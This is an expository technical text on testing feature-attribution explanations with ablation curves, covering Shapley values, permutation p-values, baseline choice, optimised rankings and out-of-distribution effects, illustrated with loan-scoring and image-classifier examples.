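Haddad, Barkan and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Local Completeness*, use this kind of comparison to produce explanations for image classifiers. They start from the weakness of efficiency, which they call completeness: even a flat map, with the same score for every pixel, satisfies it after rescaling. They instead require the scores in each of many different parts of the image to add up to the model's response when only that part is visible.

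They illustrate this with a photograph of an owl, to which the classifier gives a response of 0.8. The response stays the same in three copies with different areas blacked out. If no score is negative and the scores in the visible area must sum to 0.8 in each image, all of the attribution must lie in the strip containing the owl, which is visible in all four images.

Real models rarely allow an exact solution. In the four-feature example, keeping only *a* gives an output of 2, but the Shapley value of *a* is 3.5. Haddad and colleagues call this difference the completeness gap. Their method draws many random masks and adjusts the scores over 500 steps of gradient descent to make the squared gaps small. It also includes terms that favour smooth and sparse maps.

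On 10,000 photographs and one of the networks tested, the method had better average deletion and insertion scores than any of the 12 other methods run on that network. This is some evidence that scores which fit many subsets also produce good orderings. One variant also tracks the difference between the insertion and deletion scores for each photograph and keeps the map with the largest difference. It raised that difference from 51.4 to 56.4, but a method is expected to do well on a measure it uses to select its maps.

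Testers could also use the completeness gap to check an explanation from any source. To check this method's maps, they would need new masks, because the optimisation has already fitted the maps to the old ones.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even correct scores may not answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers someone who wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves a little from its present value. A loan applicant might ask whether borrowing slightly less would lower her risk score.

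Two models can have the same ablation curve but respond differently to a small change in a feature. Suppose each model has one feature, *x*, which is 1 at the explicand and 0 at the baseline. The first model returns *x*. The second returns 3*x* up to *x* = 0.5 and 2 − *x* after that. Both return 1 at the explicand and 0 at the baseline, so efficiency requires an attribution of 1 in both cases. An ablation test that replaces *x* with its baseline value also gives the same curve for both, falling from 1 to 0. But a small increase in *x* from the explicand raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The attributions and curves correctly describe the effect of moving to the baseline, but they don't determine the effect of a smaller change.

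The main theorem extends this to any number of features for attribution methods that satisfy efficiency and linearity. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score its own function would give it. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the small range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which moderately sized neural networks can do.

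Suppose the user tries to decide between two local behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling", from the attributions alone. Sensitivity is the rate at which she detects the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the rate at which she correctly rules it out. In the worst case over the models in the class,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss achieves as much. The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the explicand and still receive the same attribution.

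A worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They used feature attributions to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method worked well on images.

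The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where attributions recover the model's behaviour exactly, and gradients are reliable for small enough changes. For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. In one of their examples, the user wants to know whether changing ten pixels, perhaps a watermark on an X-ray, by 5 percent changes the output by more than 1 percent. If the output cannot change faster than the input, a test using about 20,000 model evaluations detects such an effect over 90 percent of the time and never gives a false positive.

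*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a different impossibility result, in which a single group of correlated features is enough to make ordinary attributions fail. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. In the redundancy example, one score of 3 for *a* and *b* together would match the effect of removing both, without having to be divided between them.

### Sufficient reasons

A formal sufficient reason is another kind of explanation, and it provides a guarantee that no ablation curve does. It is a set of features such that, as long as they keep the explicand's values, the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take. The set is usually also minimal, so dropping any feature from it would break the guarantee.

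Suppose the four-feature model refuses a loan whenever its output is above 1, and each feature can be 0 or 1. Keeping *a* and setting the rest to 0 gives an output of 2, so the model still refuses the loan and *a* appears to be sufficient. But if *c* is then changed to 1, the output is 0.5 and the model approves the loan. The minimal sufficient reasons are *a* with *d*, and *a* with *b*, because either pair keeps the output above 1 for every combination of the remaining features.

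The sufficiency score from *ERASER* uses only one altered input, so it tests much less than the similarly named "sufficient reason" requires. If five of 22 yes-or-no features form a sufficient reason, the refusal must hold for all 131,072 combinations of the other 17.

Checking so many combinations takes a lot of computation, and for features that vary continuously it requires a proof about the model instead of a list of trials. A sufficient reason also contains no scores, so its guarantee cannot confirm that 3.5 is the right score for *a*. A prediction may have several sufficient reasons, as this one does.

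### When a ranking is enough

Someone who relies on ablation curves can reply that users often need only a ranking. Shanklin and colleagues point out that people can read an attribution as a forecast of how the output will change, a ranking of the features, or just a way of selecting the top few. Under the US rules on adverse action notices, a lender must name the principal reasons for a refusal but need not describe how or why each one counted against the applicant. Scores of 3.5, 1.5 and 1 would therefore produce the same notice as scores of 100, 0.2 and 0.1. If a lender reports only the order, it does little harm that the curve doesn't test the size of the scores.

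The reply is weaker when features interact, because the order is then in doubt. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, which picks the factors with the largest Shapley values as the reasons for a refusal. In the example with the short credit history, a notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting the applicant's credit use alone would lower her log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the lender's record of her credit use was wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

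Shanklin and colleagues do not conclude that lenders should rank factors by the effect of changing each one alone. Where either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, that rule would credit neither. For *f* = 3 max(*a*, *b*) + *c*, a two-reason notice based on the correct scores would list *a* and *b*, and an applicant who fixed both would lower her score from 4 to 1. A notice based on the wrong scores, which did better on insertion, would list *a* and *c*, and fixing those would lower her score only to 3.

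## Comparing one curve with random, best and worst orderings

A local curve is hard to interpret without knowing what other orderings of the same features would produce. Some predictions drop sharply whichever feature the tester removes first, while others barely change until almost all the features are removed. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two models of four yes-or-no features. The first adds 0.7 if either *x*₁ or *x*₂ is present and 0.3 if either *x*₃ or *x*₄ is present. The second adds the same amounts only if both features in the pair are present. Both models return 1 when all four features are present. The table gives the average fall in output over the four removals.

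| Model | Worst order | Best order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either feature of a pair is enough | 0.325 | 0.600 |
| Both features of a pair are needed | 0.650 | 0.925 |

The worst ranking for the second model scores higher than the best ranking for the first. Models without interactions can also differ in their best possible scores. A linear model with coefficients 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 can reach at most 0.75, while one with coefficients 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 can reach 0.90.

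*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) adds curves for ablating each text in reverse order and in random order. These are useful because they come from the same model and input, so they indicate how far the output could have moved. The paper also divides each curve by the model's performance on the unaltered text so that every curve starts at 1, but this wouldn't help here because both models already start at 1.

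### Random orderings

A permutation test turns the comparison with random orders into a probability. The tester shuffles the features of the explicand, ablates them in that order with the usual replacement values, and computes the area score. After repeating this *m* times, the tester counts the random orders that did at least as well as the explanation. If that number is *b*, then

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}.$$

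If 12 of 999 random orders do as well, *p* = 13/1000, or 0.013.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the formula is (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1). If the explanation's ranking is no better than a shuffle, it is one of 1,000 random orders and is equally likely to finish in any place, so its chance of finishing 13th or better is 13/1000. Using *b*/*m* makes the result look stronger than it is. With 20 random orders and a limit of 0.05, a tester using *b*/*m* would pass an explanation that at most one random order matched or beat. A meaningless ranking would then pass 2 times in 21, or 9.5 percent of the time. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that testers can get the same correction by including the observed order among the random ones when they count.

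The number of orders tested limits how small *p* can be. Hama and colleagues plot curves for single house-price predictions against 20 random orders, which cannot give a *p* below 1/21. Three features have only six possible orders, so a tester should try them all, and *p* cannot fall below 1/6.

Ties can raise the limit much further. If only one of ten features affects the output, a tenth of all orders put it first, so even a perfect explanation gets a *p* of 0.1. For the model *f* = 3 max(*a*, *b*), both orders give the same deletion curve, so *p* is 1 for any explanation. A high *p* may therefore mean the test could not distinguish good rankings from bad ones on this explicand.

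A low *p* is also limited evidence, because it counts against pure chance but can leave most of an explanation's scores unchecked. If only one of 22 features matters, an explanation that ranks it first gets a *p* of 1/22, or 0.045, even if it gives large scores to all the others.

Random orders can also provide a better baseline when zero is a misleading estimate of chance. Hama and colleagues prove that the area between a curve and the straight line joining its ends averages zero over random orders when a model has no interactions between features, but the average can be quite different when it does. One of their models predicts the invariant mass of pairs of colliding electrons. In one experiment, they replaced feature values from one collision with those from another chosen at random. Ranking features by the plain gradient gave an average insertion area of 1.7, which looks better than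 chance when compared with zero but is below the random-order average of 3.8.

For images, a random ordering of pixels may be too easy to beat. Hama and colleagues cite earlier work in which some explanation methods produced nearly the same heatmap after researchers replaced a network's trained weights with random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a stricter comparison, in which the same method explains a randomised copy of the network, though the paper regards even this as a low bar. A tester could apply the idea to ablation by taking rankings from many randomised copies and ablating the trained network in those orders. If an explanation did no better than those rankings, the test would give no evidence that it reflects what the network had learned.

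### Testing many explicands

If a lender tests 200 explicands at the 0.05 level, about ten will pass even when the scores are random numbers. If 60 pass, probably no more than about ten did so by chance, so the method must be doing better than random scores on some of the explicands. But an applicant whose explanation passed cannot tell whether it passed by chance.

A simple correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. With 200 explicands, each needs a *p* of 0.00025 or less, which requires at least 3,999 random orders. For a model with 22 features, this takes about 17 million model evaluations in total. With 999 random orders, the smallest possible *p* is 0.001, so no explicand could pass.

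Using *b*/*m* instead of (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1) matters much more when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth consider 30,000 genes, each tested with 1,000 permutations. With *b*/*m*, about 30 genes will get a *p* of exactly zero even when no gene has any effect. No correction for multiple testing can remove those false findings, since zero multiplied by any number is still zero.

If an applicant asks for a test of her own explanation before anyone has seen any results, her curve needs no correction for multiple testing because there is only one test. It does need correcting if the lender ran 200 tests and showed her the most impressive curve.

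*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) compares a whole method, rather than one curve, with chance. It generates one random attribution map per image and tests whether the method tends to beat it across the images. This can work well for judging the method, but with only one random map, the *p*-value for a single image can't be lower than 1/2.

### All six orders of three features

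With few features, a tester can rank an explanation's order against every possible order. In the model *f* = 2*a* + *b* − 1.5*c* + 3*ad*, the positive Shapley values are 3.5 for *a*, 1.5 for *d* and 1 for *b*. The table shows every order for removing these three features, with *c* left in place.

| Order | Outputs after each removal | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *a*, *b*, *d* | −0.5, −1.5, −1.5 | −3.5 |
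| *a*, *d*, *b* (Shapley) | −0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | −2.5 |
| *d*, *a*, *b* | 1.5, −0.5, −1.5 | −0.5 |
| *b*, *a*, *d* | 3.5, −1.5, −1.5 | 0.5 |
| *d*, *b*, *a* | 1.5, 0.5, −1.5 | 0.5 |
| *b*, *d*, *a* | 3.5, 0.5, −1.5 | 2.5 |

Lower sums are better, so the exact Shapley order comes second and its *p* is 2/6. After *a* is removed, removing *d* has no effect but removing *b* still lowers the output by 1, so the best order removes *b* next.

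The explanation is correct, though the sums alone might suggest a mistake, because the Shapley value of *d* also counts its effect while *a* is present. The Shapley order does best under insertion, where its outputs of 2, 5 and 6 sum to 13 and no other order gets above 11.

Ordering features by Shapley value doesn't always give the best insertion curve either. We can illustrate a case from Hama and colleagues with our own numbers. Three features add 3, 2 and 1 on their own, but the first two together add 3.5 instead of 5. The Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Inserting the features in that order gives outputs of 3, 3.5 and 4.5, while swapping the last two gives 3, 4 and 4.5, which is better.

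Hama and colleagues also prove that the Shapley order is optimal when the model is an increasing function of a sum of separate feature effects, as in logistic regression. For these models, any ranking that scores worse than the best order must differ from the Shapley ranking. If the model has interactions, a worse score doesn't prove that the ranking is wrong.

Some researchers conclude that the Shapley weights should change. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) averages a feature's contributions with different weights, chosen so that the expected output approaches the model's prediction quickly as features become known. On four regression datasets, its error was lower than the Shapley value's throughout. In the example, giving more weight to small sets of features would reduce the score of *d*, since small sets are less likely to contain *a*. With enough weight on them, *d* would fall below *b* and the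 ranking would match the best deletion order, but the scores would no longer measure the same thing.

### Rescaling by the best and worst orders

Edin and colleagues use the best and worst orders to put every example on the same scale. If *A* is the average fall in output for the explanation's order, the normalised score is

$$\frac{A - A_{\text{worst}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{worst}}}.$$

The paper's printed equation subtracts the best score in the numerator, which would make every result zero or negative, but its algorithm subtracts the worst. In the six-order example, the falls sum to 16 for the Shapley order, 17 for the best order and 11 for the worst. The Shapley order's normalised score is therefore (16 − 11)/(17 − 11) = 5/6, or 0.83. The random orders average 0.5.

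Finding the best and worst orders can take a lot of computation, because even twelve features have 479,001,600 possible orders. But the area depends only on which features are missing at each step, so the outputs for 4,096 sets of features are enough to find both orders exactly. For longer inputs, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds orders one feature at a time and keeps only the most promising few at each step.

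A narrow search can miss the best order when features are redundant. For *f* = 3 max(*a*, *b*) + *c*, removing *c* lowers the output most at the first step, so a search that keeps only one candidate removes it first and gets outputs of 3, 3 and 0. Removing *a*, *b* and then *c* gives 4, 1 and 0, which has a lower sum. Edin and colleagues suspect that effects like this explain why one collection of news articles required 1,000 candidates per step, while five were enough for their other datasets. If the search misses the best order, an explanation can score above 1.

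One study tested twelve language models and eight attribution methods on five text datasets. On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest possible average fall was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second.

Rescaling often changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but it mostly preserved the ranking of methods within a model. Edin and colleagues measured this with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. When they removed the highest-scored words first, the correlation between the rankings before and after rescaling ranged from 0.25 to 0.93 for models and from 0.81 to 0.99 for methods.

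For a single explicand, rescaling cannot change which of two explanations scores higher, because both use the same limits. It can change the ranking of methods only when testers average scores over several inputs. The normalised score shows the applicant how close her explanation came to the best possible result. She should also ask for the two limits, because if they nearly coincide, a tiny difference in output can move the score from 0 to 1, and if they are equal, the score is undefined.

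### Explanations built to pass the test

If a search can find the best order, it is unclear why anyone should use another explanation. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) had already treated explaining a single input as a search for the best ablation score. Zhou and Shah (2022) pursued the question further in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. They used beam search to find word rankings that did well on deletion and insertion together, for a model that classified sentences from film reviews, averaging 19 words, as positive or negative.

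| Ranking | Average fall, deletion (higher is better) | Average gap, insertion (lower is better) | Words removed before the class changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimised | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.2% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 28.1% |
| Estimated Shapley values | 0.612 | 0.034 | 36.1% |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 40.6% |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 72.3% |

LIME fits a simple model to the original model's outputs for many altered copies of the input. The optimised rankings beat LIME on all three measures and took 4.4 seconds per sentence to compute, compared with 4.8 for LIME.

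A measure can lose its value once people optimise for it, so Zhou and Shah checked whether the search was exploiting some quirk of the score or finding partial sentences on which the model behaves strangely. Besides the measure in the last column of the table, they tried three other measures based on removing or restoring words. The optimised rankings were competitive on two of them. Random rankings did best on the third, which Zhou and Shah blame on a flaw in that measure. They also added noise to the rankings, expecting fragile ones to do much worse. The optimised rankings got worse a little faster than the others on some measures, but still did well under heavy noise.

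These checks all assume that removing an important word should change the output. For a more independent check, Zhou and Shah used models trained on reviews in which they had randomised the labels and planted words that revealed them. They then measured what share of the planted words each ranking put at the top. When they added a sentence that revealed the label to only one class, the optimised ranking scored 0.92 and LIME 0.84. When they added one to both classes, LIME scored 0.72 and the optimised ranking 0.67. When the planted words replaced common words such as "a" or "the", the estimated Shapley values scored 0.65 and the optimised ranking 0.60.

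The fear that optimised rankings would be nonsense therefore seems exaggerated. However, they had a clear lead only on ablation, not on finding the planted words.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a second network to produce rankings with good ablation scores, which avoids a new search for every input. They tested it on 1,000 photographs and four image classifiers. Its insertion area minus its deletion area averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for Petsiuk's method, although it came fifth on one of the classifiers. The rankings were stable under small changes to the input. They changed when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights, so the second network had not simply learned to outline objects.

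Møller and colleagues prove that the order with the best area also gives the best set of features at every size, provided that each best set contains the smaller ones. They admit that this condition is arguably unrealistic. It fails for deletion in *f* = 3 max(*a*, *b*) + *c*, where the best single feature to remove is *c* but the best pair is *a* and *b*, so no single ranking can give the best set at both sizes.

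Optimising the deletion order can mislead a reader. The best of the six orders puts *d* last, which suggests that *d* matters less than *b*. Yet removing *d* alone lowers the output by 3, while removing *b* alone lowers it by only 1. Zhou and Shah would reply that anyone who accepts the ablation score as the measure of quality has no grounds for preferring another ranking. That is a fair reply to a researcher who relies on the score alone, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know which single correction would change her result most.

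An order found by searching for the best curve will beat random orders almost by definition, so its low *p* is weak evidence that it would be useful for any other purpose. A tester needs a different check, such as planted clues or predictions about changes that the search never tried.

### Noise in sampled attributions

Software that estimates Shapley values from a random sample of feature orders can produce a different ranking, and so a different curve, on each run. In the four-feature example, each sampled order gives *d* a contribution of 3 if *a* comes before it and 0 otherwise, while *b* always contributes 1. With ten sampled orders, the estimate for *d* falls below 1 in about 17 percent of runs, and the software then ranks *b* above *d*. This estimation error usually improves the deletion score, because the resulting order is the one that came first in the table of six.

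Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, give a rough formula for the number of samples per feature that a tester needs to separate two scores:

$$n = \left(\frac{z}{\phi_i - \phi_j}\right)^2 (\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2).$$

Here σ² is the variance of a feature's sampled contributions, and *z* is 1.96 at the 0.05 level. For *d* and *b*, the scores differ by 0.5 and the variances are 2.25 and 0, so *n* is about 35. With that many samples, about 2 percent of runs would reverse the order of the two features.

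Real explanations can be less stable than this. Goldwasser and Hooker took 30 inputs from each of five datasets, estimated the Shapley values 50 times for each input, and tested how many of the top ranks were secure. On a dataset of German credit applicants with 20 features, for more than a quarter of the inputs they could not confirm even the top-ranked feature at the 0.05 level, and the median number of secure ranks was one. One of their algorithms takes extra samples for pairs of features whose order is still in doubt.

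A lender that estimates its attributions by sampling should therefore repeat the estimate, perhaps 50 times, and run the local ablation test on each ranking. It can report the range of the area scores and how often each feature came first. If the range is wide, the lender should sample more before judging the method. Choosing the best of the 50 curves would bias the comparison with random orderings, unless each random curve was also the best of 50.

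## Choosing what replaces an ablated feature

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the tester has to overwrite it with some value. Overwriting is meant to remove the feature, but the model uses the replacement as it would any other input. If the lender replaces an applicant's requested amount with $12,000, the model scores the applicant as someone who wants $12,000, not as someone whose request is unknown.

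The 50-year-old applicant who has six accounts and asks for 20 thousand dollars scores 2.7, including the extra 1.0 for combining a large loan with many accounts. Suppose applicants in general ask for 4, 12 or 20 thousand dollars equally often, but three quarters of 50-year-olds with six accounts ask for 20 thousand and the rest ask for 12 thousand. The lender could replace her loan amount in several ways.

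| Replacement for the amount | Average output | Fall | What the test compares her with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | −0.3 | 3.0 | Someone who asks for nothing |
| The average, 12 | 0.9 | 1.8 | Someone who asks for the average amount |
| Draws from all applicants | 1.23 | 1.47 | People who ask for the usual range of amounts |
| Draws from similar applicants | 2.25 | 0.45 | People with her accounts and age |

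All four falls are correct, but they measure different things. The last one is small because her accounts and age already suggest a large loan.

Zeros require no computation, but they are often not neutral. Nobody applies for a loan of zero dollars, and an age of zero describes a newborn. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, mentions a classifier that distinguishes black images from white ones, for which a black pixel is evidence. Zeros also cannot test features that are already zero. Covert and colleagues point out that the blank space at the top of a handwritten four distinguishes it from a nine, but those pixels are already zero, so replacing them with zeros changes nothing.

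Tan instead searches for the input on which the classifier is least certain and takes the replacement values from it. This makes the definition of "neutral" depend on the model. But even if an input is uninformative as a whole, some of its pixels may not be neutral when pasted into a photograph.

Averages are also easy to compute and usually fall within each feature's normal range. Blurring works only where neighbouring features resemble each other, as pixels do. It removes fine detail but leaves coarse shapes and colours, so it tests whether the model depends on that detail.

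Draws from the data use only values that occur in real life, but can combine them in impossible ways, such as giving a 20-year-old a 30-year credit history. They also add noise. In the example, the output after a single draw has a standard deviation of about 1.1, so estimating the average to within roughly 0.1 takes about 100 draws.

Drawing replacement values conditional on the remaining features avoids most impossible combinations. But the tester needs a second model to generate these draws, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that someone must then verify that model too. Conditional draws can also make a feature seem important when the model being explained never uses it, as happened with body mass index in the model of five-year mortality.

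### When the altered input is strange

Blacking out half a photograph or filling a sentence with zeros produces an input very unlike the data on which most models were trained. The output may then change because the input is out of distribution, regardless of which features the tester replaced. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the model's behaviour on such inputs as extrapolation. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports that a classifier can reach high confidence on black inputs with no content.

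In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal argue that the usual form of this objection is too weak, because any change in a given trained model's output is unambiguously due to the tester replacing features. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. On inputs unlike the training data, a model's output depends heavily on factors the data didn't determine, such as the random initial weights.

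One example is a model that learns the sentiment of single words. To test the model, someone replaces the word with a mask token, a special symbol for hidden text. This symbol never appeared alone in the training data, so the model's output for it is largely accidental, yet every explanation would depend on that output.

They then measured how much damage different replacements do. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, ten times each on two datasets, one about whether a sentence follows from another and one about the sentiment of film reviews. They removed a random 20, 50 or 80 percent of the words in five ways:

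- telling the model's attention mechanism to ignore the words;
- replacing them with mask tokens;
- replacing their internal representations with zeros;
- cutting them out and closing the gap;
- filling the gaps with words proposed by a language model and averaging the predictions.

The removed words were the same each time, so any difference in accuracy came from the replacement. Ignoring the words and using mask tokens lowered accuracy the least. For BERT on film reviews, zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than mask tokens did. Proposed words were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option, which is surprising, since they should produce the most natural sentences. One possible reason is that a plausible word can add its own sentiment.

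Accuracy is only a rough sign of how strange an ablated input is, but a medical study shows that the choice of replacement can affect an ablation test. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) explained a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They replaced patches with very dark or very bright ones outside the normal intensity range, replaced them with patches at the scan's minimum intensity, or used attention masking to remove them from the network's computation. The table gives average deletion areas for a random order and two explanation methods, where lower is better.

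| Order of removal | Black | Minimum intensity | White | Attention masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

The test barely distinguished either method from random removal when it used black patches, but the gap grew to 0.176 with attention masking. The replacement also affected which method scored better, though the differences between the two are too small to mean much. Poolpol and colleagues attribute the weak results to fixed values in general, but minimum-intensity patches separated Grad-CAM from random order almost as well as attention masking did. The model was right on only 57 percent of the test scans, so the same ranking may not hold for a more accurate model.

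### The shape of the hole

Replacing pixels can also add information. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good explanation highlights the object, so the test blacks out that side. The position of the black patch still shows which side the object was on.

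This matters most when researchers retrain the classifier on the altered images, a procedure called ROAR, because the new classifier can learn to predict the class from the patches. Accuracy then stays high even though the object is gone, and the explanation looks worse than it is.

Rong and colleagues describe the leak with mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another. If *C* is the class, *M* the mask that marks the removed pixels and *x*′ the altered image, then

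$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

The left side is the information about the class in the altered image. The terms on the right are the information about the class in the remaining pixel values once the mask is known, the information in the mask alone, and the information the mask adds once the altered image is known. If all removed pixels are the same unusual colour, the mask is visible in the image, so the last term is zero and all the mask's information about the class counts towards the result.

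To see how large the leak can be, they trained a network on only the masks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For some explanation methods, it classified almost 80 percent of the images correctly, compared with 85 percent for a network given the full photographs.

The ROAD (Remove and Debias) test makes removed pixels harder to detect by filling each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. If some neighbours are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot learn to detect the averages.

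Rong and colleagues ranked eight explanation methods twice, once by removing the most relevant pixels first and once by removing the least relevant first. Without retraining, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.01 with a fixed fill colour and 0.58 with the new filling. The new filling also made retraining largely unnecessary, since rankings with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were. Skipping retraining cut the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

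Agreement between two tests does not prove that either is right. A method might be good at finding irrelevant pixels but poor at finding relevant ones, and Rong and colleagues accept that perfect agreement may not be desirable. They present ROAD as a test of average performance over a dataset, but a tester can use the same filling on a single photograph to avoid leaving a bird-shaped black patch, which the classifier may still recognize as a bird.

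### Tests that favour their own kind of removal

An attribution method and an ablation test both need values to replace absent features. If they use the same values, the method has an advantage in the test. We can show this with the linear loan model, without the extra 1.0, and a 50-year-old applicant who asks for 14 thousand dollars and has six accounts. Her score is 1.1.

The amount scores 0.2 and the accounts score 0.4 when the baseline is the average applicant. They score 1.4 and 1.2 when the baseline is zeros, so their order reverses. The table shows the outputs as the tester replaces these two features.

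| Baseline used for the scores | First feature replaced | Replaced with averages | Replaced with zeros |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average applicant | Accounts | 1.1, 0.7, 0.5 | 1.1, −0.1, −1.5 |
| Zeros | Amount | 1.1, 0.9, 0.5 | 1.1, −0.3, −1.5 |

Lower curves are better, so each explanation wins the test that uses its own baseline. Neither contains an error.

Covert and colleagues found the same pattern with 100 images of handwritten digits. They computed Shapley values in two ways, once with zeros for missing pixels and once with a surrogate, a second network trained to imitate the original model's predictions when pixels are missing. They then deleted pixels, starting with the most important, and recorded the average loss. Loss rises as predictions get worse, so a higher average means the Shapley values ranked the pixels better. The original model made the predictions in the test with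 zeros, the surrogate made them in a second test, and a new model trained with missing pixels made them in a third.

| Deletion test | Shapley values with zeros | Shapley values with surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zeros | 10.286 | 4.443 |
| Surrogate | 0.466 | 3.151 |
| New model trained with missing pixels | 0.690 | 3.728 |

The test with the new model in the last row still favours the surrogate, even though neither explanation used the new model. Both the new model and the surrogate approximate conditional removal, in which the remaining pixels indicate what the missing ones probably were. The test also measures how informative the pixels are, which can differ from how the original model uses them.

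In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) nevertheless defend matching the test's replacement values to the attribution's baseline. They argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to its baseline, so a test that uses other values can introduce its own bias.

An ablation test should use the same baseline as the scores it checks, provided the question is settled first. Suppose an applicant asks why her risk is higher than the average applicant's. The scores and the test should both use the average as the baseline, because a test with zeros would check an answer to a different question. The test can still catch faulty software or a poor approximation, but it can't show that the average applicant was a sensible comparison.

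If a researcher compares methods that have different baselines but replaces ablated features with the values that one method uses, that choice decides in advance which method will look more faithful. A fair comparison either gives every method the same baseline or runs the test with each method's preferred values and reports all the results. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) claims faithfulness only under the protocol it used, because any choice of replacement biases the evaluation.

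### Tables with categories

In *BASED-XAI*, Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022) varied the baseline and the replacement values separately on tabular data. They tested three attribution methods on one synthetic dataset and four real ones, including German credit records. The baselines were the median of each feature, a sample of the training data, the five nearest neighbours of the input being explained, and a sample from the opposite class. The replacement values were medians, random draws from the data, and "max distance" values, which are as far as possible from the feature's current value.

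They added three sanity checks to the ablation curves:

- A model trained on shuffled labels shows how badly a model does when it has learned nothing useful. If the ablated model does worse than that, strange inputs are a likely cause.
- Four columns of random numbers, added to the data before training, show where the meaningful part of the ranking ends. Features that rank below them probably do not matter.
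- Ablating features in random order gives a curve that a good explanation should beat.

Max distance failed the first check most clearly. On the synthetic data, the model's performance collapsed within the first 15 percent of features ablated and fell below that of the model trained on shuffled labels. For local explanations, the area between the curve and that level where the curve fell below it, counting only features ranked above the random columns, averaged 0.024 across all datasets with max distance, compared with 0.008 with random draws and 0.007 with medians. Hameed and colleagues conclude that a steep fall in performance does not necessarily confirm that an explanation is good.

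The gap between the ablation curve and the random-order curve also depended on the baseline. Averaged over all replacement values, it was 0.229 for the opposite class, 0.195 for the training sample, 0.081 for the median and 0.037 for nearest neighbours. The paper treats this as a ranking of baselines by quality. But nearest-neighbour scores explain how an applicant differs from similar people, and none of the replacements made that comparison, which may account for some of the small gap.

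Categorical features need special care because software usually stores each one as several yes-or-no columns. If a loan can be for a car, a house or a wedding, replacing each column with its average describes a loan that is partly for all three. Replacing only the "car" column can leave a loan with no purpose. Hameed and colleagues instead add up the columns' scores, rank the loan's purpose as one feature, and replace it with a valid category, such as the most common one.

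A tester can use the random order on a single explicand, and the random columns too if the lender trained the model with them. The limit set by shuffled labels is harder to use because it describes performance over many cases.

### Training the model to accept gaps

Another remedy is to train the model on altered inputs as well as ordinary ones. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training text with only 5 to 50 percent of its words left in place. Accuracy on ablated texts rose by up to 22.9 points, while accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.7 points on average.

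Training models on inputs with gaps also lowered the ablation scores. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages, Hase and colleagues used random search to find the words whose removal lowered a model's confidence most. Confidence fell by an average of 55.8 points for ordinary models and 31.6 for those trained with gaps. Hase and colleagues suggest that strange inputs make it easier to push a model's confidence to an extreme. The comparison can't show how much of the 55.8-point fall was an artefact, because the retrained models may also use the words differently.

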